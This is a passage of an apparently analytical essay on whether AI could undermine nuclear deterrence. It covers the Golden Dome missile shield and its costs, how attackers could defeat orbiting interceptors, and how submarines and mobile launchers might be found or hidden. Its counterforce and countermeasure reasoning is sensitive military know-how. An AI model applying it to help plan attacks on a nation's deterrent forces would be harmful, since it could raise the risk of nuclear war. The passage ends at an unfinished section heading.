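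However, a proof shows only that software meets its specification, and the specification may be inadequate. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers. A tiny rounding error in the battery's clock had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running, far longer than the designers had expected. If the specification had covered only short periods of use, engineers could have proved the same software correct. In missile defence the hardest part to specify is what an enemy warhead will look like to a sensor, and the enemy can change that. If a neural network identifies the warheads, engineers can prove that the code runs the network correctly, but not that the network will correctly identify an object that was not in its training data.

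A missile shield would still lack a realistic test. To be 95% confident that a system has less than a 10% chance of failing outright, its owner would need to see it succeed in 29 independent trials in a row. Exercises cannot provide those trials because they cannot reproduce a nuclear attack by an enemy who has studied the system and kept its best countermeasures secret. AI might reduce the true risk of failure to 1% without giving a president any way to know that it was not 20%.

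### Nitze's criteria, Brilliant Pebbles and the end of the treaty

Software was only one possible reason not to build a shield. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, said that any new defence should meet two conditions besides working. It had to survive a direct attack, because a vulnerable defence would tempt an enemy to strike it first. It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences had to be cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome them. Strategists call this comparison the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount the defender must spend to counter a weapon divided by the amount the attacker spent to add it. If the ratio is above one, a rival of similar wealth can defeat the shield by building more missiles. Reagan adopted the criteria as policy that year.

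Brilliant Pebbles, which the physicists Lowell Wood and Edward Teller promoted in the late 1980s, came closer to the Eastport panel's advice than any other SDI design. It would have put thousands of small interceptors into orbit to hit missiles soon after launch, while their engines were still burning. Each interceptor would have carried its own sensors and computer, so an enemy could not have disabled the system by destroying a few large battle stations. By 1991 the Cold War was ending, and the administration of George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping at most 200 warheads, with about 1,000 Pebbles. The Clinton administration cancelled the project in 1993.

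In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, arguing that it needed protection from terrorists and from states such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia responded by dropping an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The United States activated a ground-based system in 2004. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, the system now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and an attack of even moderate size would overwhelm them.

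### Golden Dome in December 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger shield, with interceptors in space, meant to protect against every kind of missile from any country, including Russia and China. That May he said the system, by then called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be complete within three years (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026).

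The plan has since become slower, and its first stage much more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now expects it to cost about $185 billion through 2035. The first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect and improve equipment that the Pentagon already owns. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that this stage is intended to deter a limited attack by a rogue state, or a "decapitation" strike meant to kill American leaders before they can order a response. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

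Guetlein has not committed to producing the space-based interceptors. "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production," he told lawmakers, as quoted in MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. In April the Space Force announced it had chosen twelve companies to develop prototypes, under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion. On 1 December the Russian news agency Interfax, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the group writing software to control the interceptors, after they fell short in the first round of tests. SpaceX still works on other parts of Golden Dome, and companies including Anduril and Lockheed Martin remain in the interceptor competition.

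Funding may decide Golden Dome's future sooner than engineering does. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April, and by August the programme had committed 90% of its funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). The administration wants most of next year's money to come through a bill that needs only Republican votes. But Democrats will control Congress from January, and they have questioned the cost of the interceptors and the need for them, the Russian outlet The Insider reports.

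### Why stopping ten missiles takes 7,800 satellites

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does nonpartisan cost analysis for Congress, estimated that a shield with roughly the capabilities Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years (*Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System*, 2026). About 60% of that would pay for space-based interceptors. CBO assumes 7,800 of them, enough to shoot at ten long-range missiles launched almost together, though without a guarantee of hitting them.

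The number of interceptors is so large because nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* quotes CBO's explanation. An interceptor has only three to five minutes to reach a missile before the missile's engines stop, so it must already be close, at an altitude of about 300 to 500 kilometres. A satellite that low circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and is within reach of a given launch site for only a few minutes. To take two shots at each of ten missiles, the defence needs 20 satellites in range, and CBO's figures mean keeping about 390 in orbit for each one in range.

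A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the sensors and computers take a minute to detect a launch and respond, which leaves the interceptor two minutes to fly. At five kilometres per second, it can travel 600 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 1/450 of the Earth's surface, so about one in 450 evenly spread satellites would be close enough.

Thin air at the satellites' altitude drags them down after about five years, so the shield CBO analyzed would need nearly 1,600 new ones a year and roughly 30,000 over two decades. CBO estimates that each would cost $22 million on average.

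The cost grows in proportion to the size of the attack. CBO's figures imply 780 satellites for each missile in a salvo, and Russia could fire a salvo of roughly 300 missiles from land.

| Missiles launched together | Satellites in orbit | First set at $22 million each | Yearly replacements | First set if satellites cost a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,800 | $172 billion | $34 billion | $17 billion |
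| 16 (one submarine) | 12,480 | $275 billion | $55 billion | $27 billion |
| 100 | 78,000 | $1.7 trillion | $340 billion | $172 billion |
| 300 | 234,000 | $5.1 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |

At today's prices, the system in the last row is unaffordable, since replacements alone would cost about as much each year as the American military budget. At a tenth of the price, the first set would cost about $500 billion and replacements about $100 billion a year. A rich country could afford that if it thought the system would make it safe.

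Two shots per missile would not be enough for safety, though. If each interceptor hit its target 80% of the time, 4% of the missiles would escape both shots, or 12 out of 300, and each might carry several warheads. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 300 with this layer alone, the defence would need either two shots per missile with interceptors that hit about 98% of the time, or five shots per missile with the 80% kind, which would take 585,000 satellites. These figures assume that interceptors fail independently of one another.

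Guetlein has responded that CBO "is not estimating what I'm building", the Atlantic Council reports. CBO largely agrees, since it had no official design and instead priced a hypothetical system that fits the order. It suggests that the Pentagon may be planning something smaller or paying for parts of the system from other budgets. The estimate also depends on the design. A year earlier, CBO had updated two older studies of smaller constellations, which Defense News (2025) puts at 1,300 to 2,000 interceptors. Cheaper launches brought the 20-year costs of those constellations down to between $161 billion and $542 billion, CBO found, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

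Scaling the estimate up to 300 missiles mainly assumes that they are all launched from the same area. If launches are spread out, satellites over different regions can all take part. The Eastport panel calculated that, with weapons that have a range of 2,000 kilometres, only 2.5% of the force could engage missiles from a single launch point, but about 10% could engage missiles from a launch area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres. Russia's missile bases stretch across thousands of kilometres, so 234,000 may be several times too high for an attack from all of them. The figure is more realistic for China, whose new silo fields at Yumen and Hami have room for about 230 missiles and are less than 400 kilometres apart.

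The panel noted that a retaliating state should concentrate its missiles to get through a shield but spread them out to survive a first strike. A state can't do both with the same missiles unless it puts them on submarines, which hide separately and can each fire a whole salvo from one spot.

Few planners expect a shield to stop 300 missiles by itself. In the earlier example, a disarming strike destroyed 95% of 300 weapons and left 15. If those 15 were missiles fired together from one area, the defence would need about 11,700 satellites, only 50% more than CBO assumed. Lamb and Grego list such a "ragged retaliation" among the limited attacks that some experts want a smaller system to stop. Russia or China can therefore see a shield as a way to stop the missiles that survive a first strike, even if its owner describes it as protection against North Korea.

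### Where AI could help the defence

Cheaper rockets have already produced most of the savings they can. CBO assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, lower than typical prices today. At that price, launches account for less than 5% of the cost of the interceptor layer, and the satellites account for nearly all the rest. AI could therefore cut the cost substantially only by making the satellites cheaper to design and build, through automated engineering and mass production. Deploying thousands of satellites is no longer far-fetched. SpaceX recently launched its 10,000th Starlink communications satellite, according to Forecast International's *Orbits, Budgets, and Absenteeism* (2026), although Starlink satellites don't carry a rocket that has to hit an accelerating missile.

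Faster decisions would also help, because the area an interceptor can reach grows with the square of its flying time. If AI saved 30 seconds between detection and firing in the example above, the interceptor's reach would grow from 600 to 750 kilometres, and the defence would need about a third fewer satellites. But leaders would have to give up control over the decision to fire. The National Academies point out that in ground-based boost-phase defence, the commander on the spot would need advance permission to fire as soon as a sensor detects a threatening missile. With satellites, that authority would in practice pass to the software, which could mistake a space launch for an attack.

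Better assignment of interceptors to targets would probably help less. The Eastport panel's 20% figure is a rough guide to how much near-perfect coordination would add to a sensible decentralised system.

The greatest gain would come from telling warheads apart from decoys, because that would let the defence wait until after the boost phase. Warheads then coast for 20 minutes or more, so many more satellites come within reach of them. Simulations cited by the panel suggested that 30% to 40% of an orbiting force could fight in this phase. If 300 missiles carried three warheads each and the defence took two shots at every warhead, it would need about 5,100 satellites, assuming 35% of them could take part, compared with 234,000 for the boost phase. But if each warhead travelled with ten decoys that the defence couldn't rule out, it would need about 57,000. Guetlein has named interceptors for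 this phase as a possible alternative if boost-phase ones prove too expensive.

Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon and a warhead follow the same path. Sensors have to tell them apart by small differences in heat, shape and movement, and AI is good at combining such weak signals. But the attacker can remove many of these differences by putting each warhead inside a balloon, so that it looks like a decoy, and by making the balloons slightly different from one another, so that no single feature identifies the warhead. An algorithm can't extract information that the sensors never received. It will also have few examples to learn from, because governments have good reason not to fly their best decoys where a rival can record them. Progress in sensors, perhaps including some that touch or push the objects to find out which are heavy, may matter more than progress in AI.

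However advanced AI becomes, it cannot keep a satellite in low orbit above one missile field. AI might help engineers build faster interceptors, but chemical fuels hold limited energy, and extra speed makes each interceptor heavier. Lasers would partly avoid these limits because their beams arrive almost instantly and one satellite can fire many times. But a laser would need to hold its beam on a missile until the missile failed, and the attacker could add heat-resistant coatings or make its missiles spin. If AI makes a shield against a major power practical, lasers or reliable recognition of decoys seem more plausible means than hundreds of thousands of small rockets in orbit.

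### How an attacker could respond

The simplest way to counter the shield is to build more missiles. One more missile in the salvo would require the defence to add 780 satellites, at an initial cost of about $17 billion. If the missile and its silo cost $200 million, the cost-exchange ratio is about 86. To meet Nitze's standard, the defence would have to become about 86 times cheaper relative to the missiles it faces. A tenfold fall in the price of satellites would cut the ratio to 8.6, but if AI also halved the cost of the missile, it would rise to about 17. The ratio matters less if the rival is much poorer or can't build missiles fast enough to keep up. Launching missiles without warheads would be cheaper still, because the defence has to intercept missiles in the boost phase before it can tell what they carry.

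An attacker could also build missiles whose engines burn for less time. In the earlier example, the interceptor had two minutes to fly. If the missile finished burning a minute sooner, the interceptor could fly only half as far, and the defence would need four times as many satellites, or about 31,000 instead of 7,800. Engineers in the 1980s thought a specially designed booster might burn for only about a minute, which would leave this kind of interceptor almost no time to fly. Such missiles would be heavier for the same payload, and a country with hundreds of older ones would need years to replace them.

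Attacking the satellites may be easier than outrunning them. CBO's shield has 7,800 interceptors, but only about 20 need to be within reach of the launch site at any given moment. An attacker that destroyed those 20 just before firing would open a gap for a few minutes, until others moved into place. The satellites could defend themselves, but every interceptor they used to do so would leave one fewer to use against the missiles. A nuclear explosion in space could damage many more satellites, and an American test in 1962 disabled several. Debris from a large attack might also make low orbits hazardous for everyone. AI could help the satellites dodge attacks and warn one another. Even so, the shield would have to be able to survive an attack, which Nitze thought was the most important condition for stability, because a vulnerable shield invites an enemy to strike it first.

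Russia has also built weapons that avoid the shield's main defences. President Putin presented several of them in March 2018 and called them an answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which could fly low and take long detours to avoid radars. Russia said that the missile flew about 14,000 kilometres in some 15 hours on 21 October 2025. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo the size of a small submarine, meant to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal city. Putin announced a week later that Russia had launched one from a submarine and run it on its reactor for the first time.

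Burevestnik and Poseidon add little to what Russia can do today, because its ordinary missiles would already overwhelm any American defence. They make more sense as insurance against a future shield that works. Both are slow, and Golden Dome is supposed to stop cruise missiles such as Burevestnik. Fighter aircraft could spot Burevestnik and shoot it down at the speed it flew in the October test, if they knew where to look. No missile defence could stop Poseidon, but only a few special submarines can carry it, and a rival that could track those submarines could sink them before they fired.

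## Finding ballistic-missile submarines

Ballistic-missile submarines are nuclear-powered boats that can fire long-range missiles while submerged. An attacker that knew where one was could sink it with a torpedo or a nuclear depth charge, so its survival depends mainly on staying hidden. A method of finding every boat at once would expose the best-protected part of the American arsenal, and all of Britain's, to attack. Writers on the subject call this possibility "transparent oceans".

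### How submarines stay hidden

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar and nearly all other radio waves close to the surface. Light travels further, but even in clear water it fades within a few hundred metres. Sound can travel for hundreds of kilometres, so navies have mostly hunted submarines by listening for them. Designers have responded by isolating the machinery from the hull and fitting quieter propellers, so that a submarine's sound is soon lost in the background noise of waves, ships and marine life. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) points out that nuclear submarines are now so hard to detect that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

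American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Chinese and Russian submarines patrol closer to home, in areas that Stefanick estimates at about 3 million square kilometres for each country.

Finding a submarine once is of little use unless the attacker can keep following it. A submarine moving at 5 knots, or about 9 kilometres an hour, could have gone in any direction since the last contact, so the area where it might be keeps growing. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says that a one-megaton depth charge could destroy a modern submarine from 2.25 miles (3.6 kilometres) away, which gives a rough idea of how many charges it would take to bomb that whole area.

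| Time since last contact | Distance the boat may have gone | Area it may be in | Depth charges needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 km | 270 km² | 7 |
| 6 hours | 56 km | 9,700 km² | 240 |
| 1 day | 222 km | 155,000 km² | 3,800 |
| 3 days | 667 km | 1.4 million km² | 34,000 |

An hour after last locating a submarine, the attacker could still destroy it by barraging the whole area it could have reached. After a day, this would take about as many warheads as the United States has in its stockpile.

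### Why finding most of the boats is not enough

Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one when the strike begins. If those chances are independent, the attacker has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of locating all ten. Raising that to 90% would require about a 99% chance of locating each submarine.

A submarine force is easier to defeat when fewer boats are at sea. If an attacker has a 90% chance of tracking each boat, it has an 81% chance of tracking both boats in a patrol of two. Britain and France normally keep only one boat each on patrol, and Pimpale argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would have to find only a handful. In a crisis, though, a government would send out every boat that could sail.

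Missing even one boat could be disastrous. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated that an American boat normally carries about 90 warheads on 20 missiles. A Chinese boat carries only 12 missiles, but all 12 would come from one spot, and the system of 7,800 orbiting interceptors considered by the Congressional Budget Office could engage only ten.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

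The United States once tracked Soviet missile submarines for years at a time. In the 1960s and 1970s, their missiles had such short ranges that the submarines had to approach the American coast. Those based in the Arctic reached the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy laid hydrophones (underwater microphones) as part of its Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). In deep water, layers of different temperature and pressure trap sound and carry it for hundreds of kilometres, so a few arrays could cover a wide area.

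Finabel (2026), a European military research body, reports that even at its peak SOSUS could locate a submarine only to within about 97 kilometres. Aircraft or attack submarines then had to search an area of roughly 30,000 square kilometres.

By the 1980s Soviet submarines could hit the United States with missiles from Arctic waters, and the Soviet Union began keeping them in "bastions", home waters that its ships, aircraft and other submarines could defend. The United States responded with hydrophone arrays towed behind ships, taps on Soviet undersea cables, and attack submarines that followed Soviet boats from port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The Navy never tested in war whether it could sink them all before any fired.

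The advantage faded as Soviet submarines became quieter. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union until 1985, had also revealed how easily the US Navy could follow them. After the Cold War the United States cut its attack submarine force, which fell from 96 boats in 1985 to 50 in 2022. James Fanell, a retired naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese ballistic-missile submarines were no longer loud enough for the Navy to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. He was arguing for following them all the time, so he had reason to stress the difficulty, but Stefanick's calculations support his claim.

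The Soviet Union never had comparable success against American boats. Cote (2019) writes that people have repeatedly feared or hoped that new technology would make the oceans transparent, and that from an American perspective those fears are as unfounded now as before. But the Cold War shows that a large lead in quieting and sonar can expose one side's submarines while the other side's stay hidden. A lead in AI would matter most if it could recreate that imbalance.

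### How long a search takes

Stefanick considers a hypothetical hunt for five Russian or Chinese submarines, using assumptions that favour the hunters. Each submarine patrols a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the United States knows the boundaries. It sends two attack submarines into each area, which move at 10 kilometres an hour, detect anything within 10 kilometres, never raise a false alarm and meet no resistance.

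Together, the two hunters sweep 400 square kilometres an hour and cover their area once in about 63 days. If the missile boats stayed still, the hunters would find them all in that time. But a moving boat can enter water that the hunters have already searched. If its movements are effectively random, the chance of finding it by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the time needed to cover the area once. The chance of finding any given boat reaches 95% after about three times T, or roughly 180 days. The chance of having found all five boats is about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180 days.

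According to the formula, the hunters would need to search about 240 times faster to have a 90% chance of finding all five boats within a day. That would take 2,400 submarines instead of ten, sensors with a range of 2,400 kilometres instead of ten, or some combination of more hunters, higher speed and longer range. The ten submarines in the example are a fifth of the American attack fleet, which would have many other tasks in a war. American ballistic-missile submarines would be even harder to find, because their patrol areas are at least several times larger.

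### Listening and sending out sound

Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the hunter. Its range depends heavily on the target's speed. Stefanick cites Chinese researchers who estimated the range at which American equipment could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. An array towed by a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49. A large SOSUS array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90.

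AI can help find submarines by picking out faint, regular sounds from background noise. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the main technologies in this debate and found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection. He called the gains evolutionary and thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely in the coming decades.

A rough calculation supports him. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, software that could detect a signal four times weaker would double the range and halve the search time, from 180 days to 90 in Stefanick's example. To increase the range 240 times, the software would have to detect signals almost 60,000 times weaker. Meanwhile, noise in the Barents Sea, one of Russia's bastions, has recently been rising about tenfold every ten years as shipping increases. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds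 that warming water is also shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of the best low-frequency systems at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. With a range of 100 kilometres, the 180-day hunt in the example would take 18 days. The range can be far shorter in shallow water. Stefanick gives 3.5 to 5 kilometres for one higher-frequency sonar in the Yellow Sea.

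The pulse also reveals the hunter, because a submarine can detect it from much further away than the hunter can detect the echo. Navies can reduce this problem by separating the transmitters from silent receivers, and AI could help decide where to place both and which echoes to ignore. But a rival would still notice loud pulses across its patrol areas, and would probably take them as a sign of an attack. A state defending its own waters doesn't need to hide its search, so it can use active sonar much more freely.

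### Magnetism, radar and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Ordinary magnetic detectors can sense this at about a kilometre, and developers of more sensitive quantum devices claim ranges of up to 6 kilometres. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so compared with a detector that works at 1 kilometre, one that works at 6 must be 216 times as sensitive, and one that works at 100 must be a million times as sensitive. AI could filter out some of the interference from waves, rocks and the aircraft carrying the detector, but it could not change how quickly the distortion weakens with distance.

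Even a 6-kilometre range would help an attacker with enough aircraft. One aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour could search a strip 12 kilometres wide, and a hundred could cover 10 million square kilometres in about 21 hours. Cheap, AI-built drones would make such a fleet easier to afford. However, the aircraft's height and the submarine's depth both use up part of the 6 kilometres, and no navy has shown that it can achieve that range over the open ocean. Stefanick adds that a more sensitive detector is easier to fool with decoys that imitate a submarine's magnetic field.

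A moving submarine leaves a wake that may spread upward and slightly alter the sea surface, and radar could detect the change. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image, work at night and through cloud. Chinese researchers simulated this method and found that it could work under the right conditions. But the chance of detection fell sharply when the wind was strong or the submarine was slow or deep, and ballistic-missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep.

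Pimpale still considers wake detection highly promising, because much of the remaining work is simulation and signal processing, which AI could speed up. The software would also have to avoid false alarms. Suppose it divides 10 million square kilometres into one-kilometre squares and wrongly flags one square in 100,000. Every satellite pass would then produce 100 false contacts in an area containing perhaps ten submarines. AI can reduce the error rate, but a navy would have to train it mostly on examples of its own submarines, because it rarely knows exactly where a rival's were when a satellite passed overhead.

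Laser ranging, or lidar, measures how long a pulse of light takes to return. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* puts lidar's present limit at a depth of about 200 metres and says that some experts expect it to reach 500. That would be a huge improvement, because even in water clear enough to let 97% of the light through each metre, the return from 500 metres would be almost 100 million times weaker than the return from 200.

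Clouds block lasers too, and they cover the Taiwan Strait for between half and nearly 80% of the time. Pimpale replies that an attacker can choose a clear day. Waiting for clear skies works against one or two boats, but less well against many. If each of ten patrol areas independently has an even chance of clear skies, all ten will be clear on about one day in a thousand. The attacker can't find the boats one by one as the weather changes, because each position is out of date within hours. Neither radar nor lidar works through the Arctic ice, under which Russian boats often operate.

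Pimpale also raises a more exotic possibility, which is to detect the neutrinos that submarine reactors emit. No shield can stop these particles, and physicists recently used a target weighing only 3 kilograms to detect neutrinos from a reactor. But that detector was about 20 metres from a large power station. At 20 kilometres the signal would be a million times weaker, and a submarine's reactor is much smaller than a power station's. Pimpale's proposal depends on a quantum effect that might make detectors far more sensitive, though nobody knows whether it is physically possible. If superintelligence made submarines easy to find, it might well do so through a method like this, which no navy is preparing for.

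### Underwater drones and sensor networks

An attacker could avoid searching by following each boat from the moment it left port. Drones would be cheaper than attack submarines for this, but their energy is limited. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that a large drone with an improved power system could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9 kilometres an hour. That trip would take less than two weeks, while a ballistic-missile submarine's patrol can last more than two months.

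Drones could take over from one another, but the next one would have to be close to wherever the submarine had gone. Stefanick assumes that drones could signal each other over 10 kilometres, which he considers generous. At that range, the attacker would need about 100,000 drones on station to cover 10 million square kilometres, and many more in transit or repair. With a range of 30 kilometres, about 11,000 would be enough, but the submarine could detect the louder signals more easily.

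AI would probably improve drones more than it would improve any of the sensors above. It could let them navigate, avoid obstacles and follow a target without human control, and automated factories could make thousands of them affordable. Pimpale suggests that small nuclear reactors could solve the energy problem. Stefanick expects such drones would have to be so large and quiet that they would cost nearly as much as attack submarines.

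China is investing heavily in this field. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China could take the lead in fielding new undersea systems, because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing to deploy imperfect equipment. He thought the challenge to the US Navy would be greatest in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. China has also laid sensors on the seabed, which its leaders have described as part of an "Undersea Great Wall", according to Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute. Such sensors can cover straits and coastal seas, but covering an ocean is much harder. One witness told the UK Parliament that NASA had once combined several kinds of sensor to observe everything in a patch of water about 25 miles off the coast, and that nobody could do this across the entire ocean.

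The boldest recent claim comes from a Chinese study of August 2025, in which Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute and his colleagues designed an AI system to direct anti-submarine operations. *AI may cut submarine's survival chance to 5%* (2025), from the news agency Report, says the system may reduce a submarine's chance of survival to that level. Asia Times reports that two British analysts, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, replied that reaching 5% would require many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Even a 5% chance of survival would be too high for a disarming strike, because if each of ten boats independently had that chance, the chance that at least one survived would be about 40%.

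### If undersea sensing advanced ten times faster

All these estimates start from present-day science, which may be a poor guide for navies if research speeds up. The US Navy plans for each Columbia-class boat to serve for 42 years, so the last of the twelve, which should enter service in the early 2040s, would retire in the 2080s. Under the tenfold speed-up imagined by Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI, science would reach by 2040 the level planners had expected in 2130.

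The scenario is a useful warning about long-lived equipment, but it doesn't establish how far away those sensors could detect a submarine. Sonar has improved for decades, but passive detection ranges have shrunk because submarines became quieter faster than sonar improved. A century of progress might make magnetic detectors a million times more sensitive, but the sea's own magnetic noise might make the extra sensitivity useless.

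Pimpale thinks a state with a large enough AI lead could build a working surveillance system in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI. The attacker could therefore exploit a weakness before the defender had redesigned its boats. This timetable is a judgement. Pimpale accepts that no single detection method would be decisive, and he does not calculate how many boats the methods would find together. He is also unsure how much AI would help with mass production, which the plan depends on.

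Officials who have worked on nuclear policy also disagree. On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former State Department official Chris McGuire said the United States can't count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, did not think the oceans would become transparent soon, but he said even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

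### Decoys, noise and protected waters

The defender can respond without building new submarines. Stefanick argues that new technology will help protect missile submarines sooner and more cheaply than it will help find them, largely because the defender can work close to home. Its drones have short distances to travel, its sensors can send data ashore by cable, and its aircraft and air defences can drive off the attacker's aircraft. It can also record the same waters continuously, which gives its AI better data on normal background conditions there.

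While a hunter searches a bastion for a missile boat, the defender is searching for the hunter. If the defender's sensors would find the hunter at a rate a, and the hunter would find the missile boat at a rate b, the chance that the defender succeeds first is a / (a + b). If the rates are equal, each hunter has an even chance of finding its target first, but with one hunter in each of five areas, the chance that all five do so is only about 3%. A missile boat that is being followed can also lead the hunter past friendly sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

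Decoys make the search longer. Russia has developed an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometres. If each of ten boats had nine convincing decoys, the attacker would have 100 contacts to follow. Returning to recharge after about six days at 5 knots might reveal a battery-powered decoy, so such decoys would work better against a brief search than against months of constant tracking. Defenders can also jam sonar with noise, send false echoes to radar satellites and lay mines. Generative AI could make false signals more varied, though Stefanick notes that playing a recording of a submarine already works fairly well.

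Protecting a bastion uses ships and submarines that a navy might need elsewhere. The United States has instead relied on quiet boats and the size of the ocean, but it could adopt some of the same defences near its bases. Britain is already planning a network called Atlantic Bastion, partly to protect the waters where its missile boats patrol, and the navy expected to have the first sensors in place by the end of 2026, according to the UK Defence Journal.

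Stefanick's conclusion that submarines will remain secure for at least 20 years depends on the major powers' technology advancing roughly in parallel. Pimpale assumes that AI gives one of them a lead of many years, in which case the attacker's sensors could improve faster than the defender's countermeasures. For example, the defender might rely on decoys that play the sound of a submarine, unaware that the attacker has a magnetic detector they would not fool. But the defender could start moving its submarines into better-protected waters as soon as it noticed the attacker building and testing hundreds of unusual aircraft or satellites.

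## Finding mobile missiles and destroying silos

Russia, China and North Korea also carry nuclear missiles on heavy trucks called mobile launchers. Like a submarine, a launcher survives because the attacker does not know where it is. Launchers are easier to find than submarines because radar can detect them in the open. A silo cannot move, so its missile survives only if the attacker's warheads miss or fail, or if the missile has already launched.

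### Launchers in garrison and on the road

Most launchers are easy to find in peacetime. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons and send them out when they raise their alert level. If a rival had 100 launchers in ten garrisons, a surprise attack with 20 warheads, two for each garrison, might destroy every launcher. Some Russian garages have sliding roofs that let crews fire from inside, but the crews would need to receive the order within minutes.

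Keeping the trucks on patrol all the time would be safer but expensive. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, Loss (2019) writes that mobile missiles place heavy demands on their crews, can use only some terrain, and are conspicuous when they go on alert. He thinks North Korea probably stores its warheads underground in peacetime, perhaps in pieces, so that its leader keeps control of them.

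North Korea already had a large force of mobile missiles when it acquired nuclear weapons. According to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026), it has more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An attacker that could not tell which launchers carried nuclear missiles would have to destroy them all, so the conventional missiles also serve as decoys. North Korea's newer long-range missiles burn solid fuel. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* notes that these missiles spend less time in the open before launch and need no fuel trucks, which satellites could spot.

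### How far a launcher can drive

Once the launchers leave their garrisons, the area in which each could be hiding grows with time, as it does for submarines, but faster. The table assumes that a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, and that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres.

| Time since last sighting | Distance the launcher may have gone | Area it may be in | Warheads needed, at least |
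|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 5 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,250 km² | 45 |

Intercontinental missiles would take half an hour to arrive. Even if the attacker knew where all 100 launchers were when it fired, it would need 4,500 warheads to cover everywhere they might have gone in that time, more than the United States has. Missiles from submarines near the rival's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, according to Pimpale. With a ten-minute flight, 500 warheads would be enough, which is a large but possible attack.

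Roads make the search easier. On a single road without junctions, a launcher that has driven for half an hour must be on a 40-kilometre stretch, 20 kilometres in either direction. Seven warheads would cover that stretch, compared with 45 in open country. Each junction adds road to cover, and some launchers can leave the road for a forest track. But a truck carrying an intercontinental missile is too heavy for many bridges and tracks, and the attacker can map the ones that can bear it.

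A weapon that could change course in flight would help even more. If the weapon received the launcher's position one minute before impact, the launcher could move only about 700 metres in that time, and a single warhead would be enough. Ordinary ballistic warheads can't change course this way, because they coast towards a point fixed when the missile releases them. Cruise missiles and drones can, but they are slower and have to get past air defences. Gliding warheads might eventually combine very high speed with the ability to change course.

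With steerable weapons, the difficulty is keeping track of each truck-mounted launcher, rather than having enough warheads. Suppose each launcher passes through ten places, such as tunnels or busy junctions, where the attacker might confuse it with another vehicle. If the attacker has a 95% chance of following the right vehicle each time, it has only a 60% chance of still tracking a given launcher after all ten. Even with a 99.9% chance each time, it would have only about a 37% chance of still tracking every launcher in a force of 100. AI that reliably recognised individual vehicles would therefore be very valuable, but it would have to be almost perfect.

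### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds

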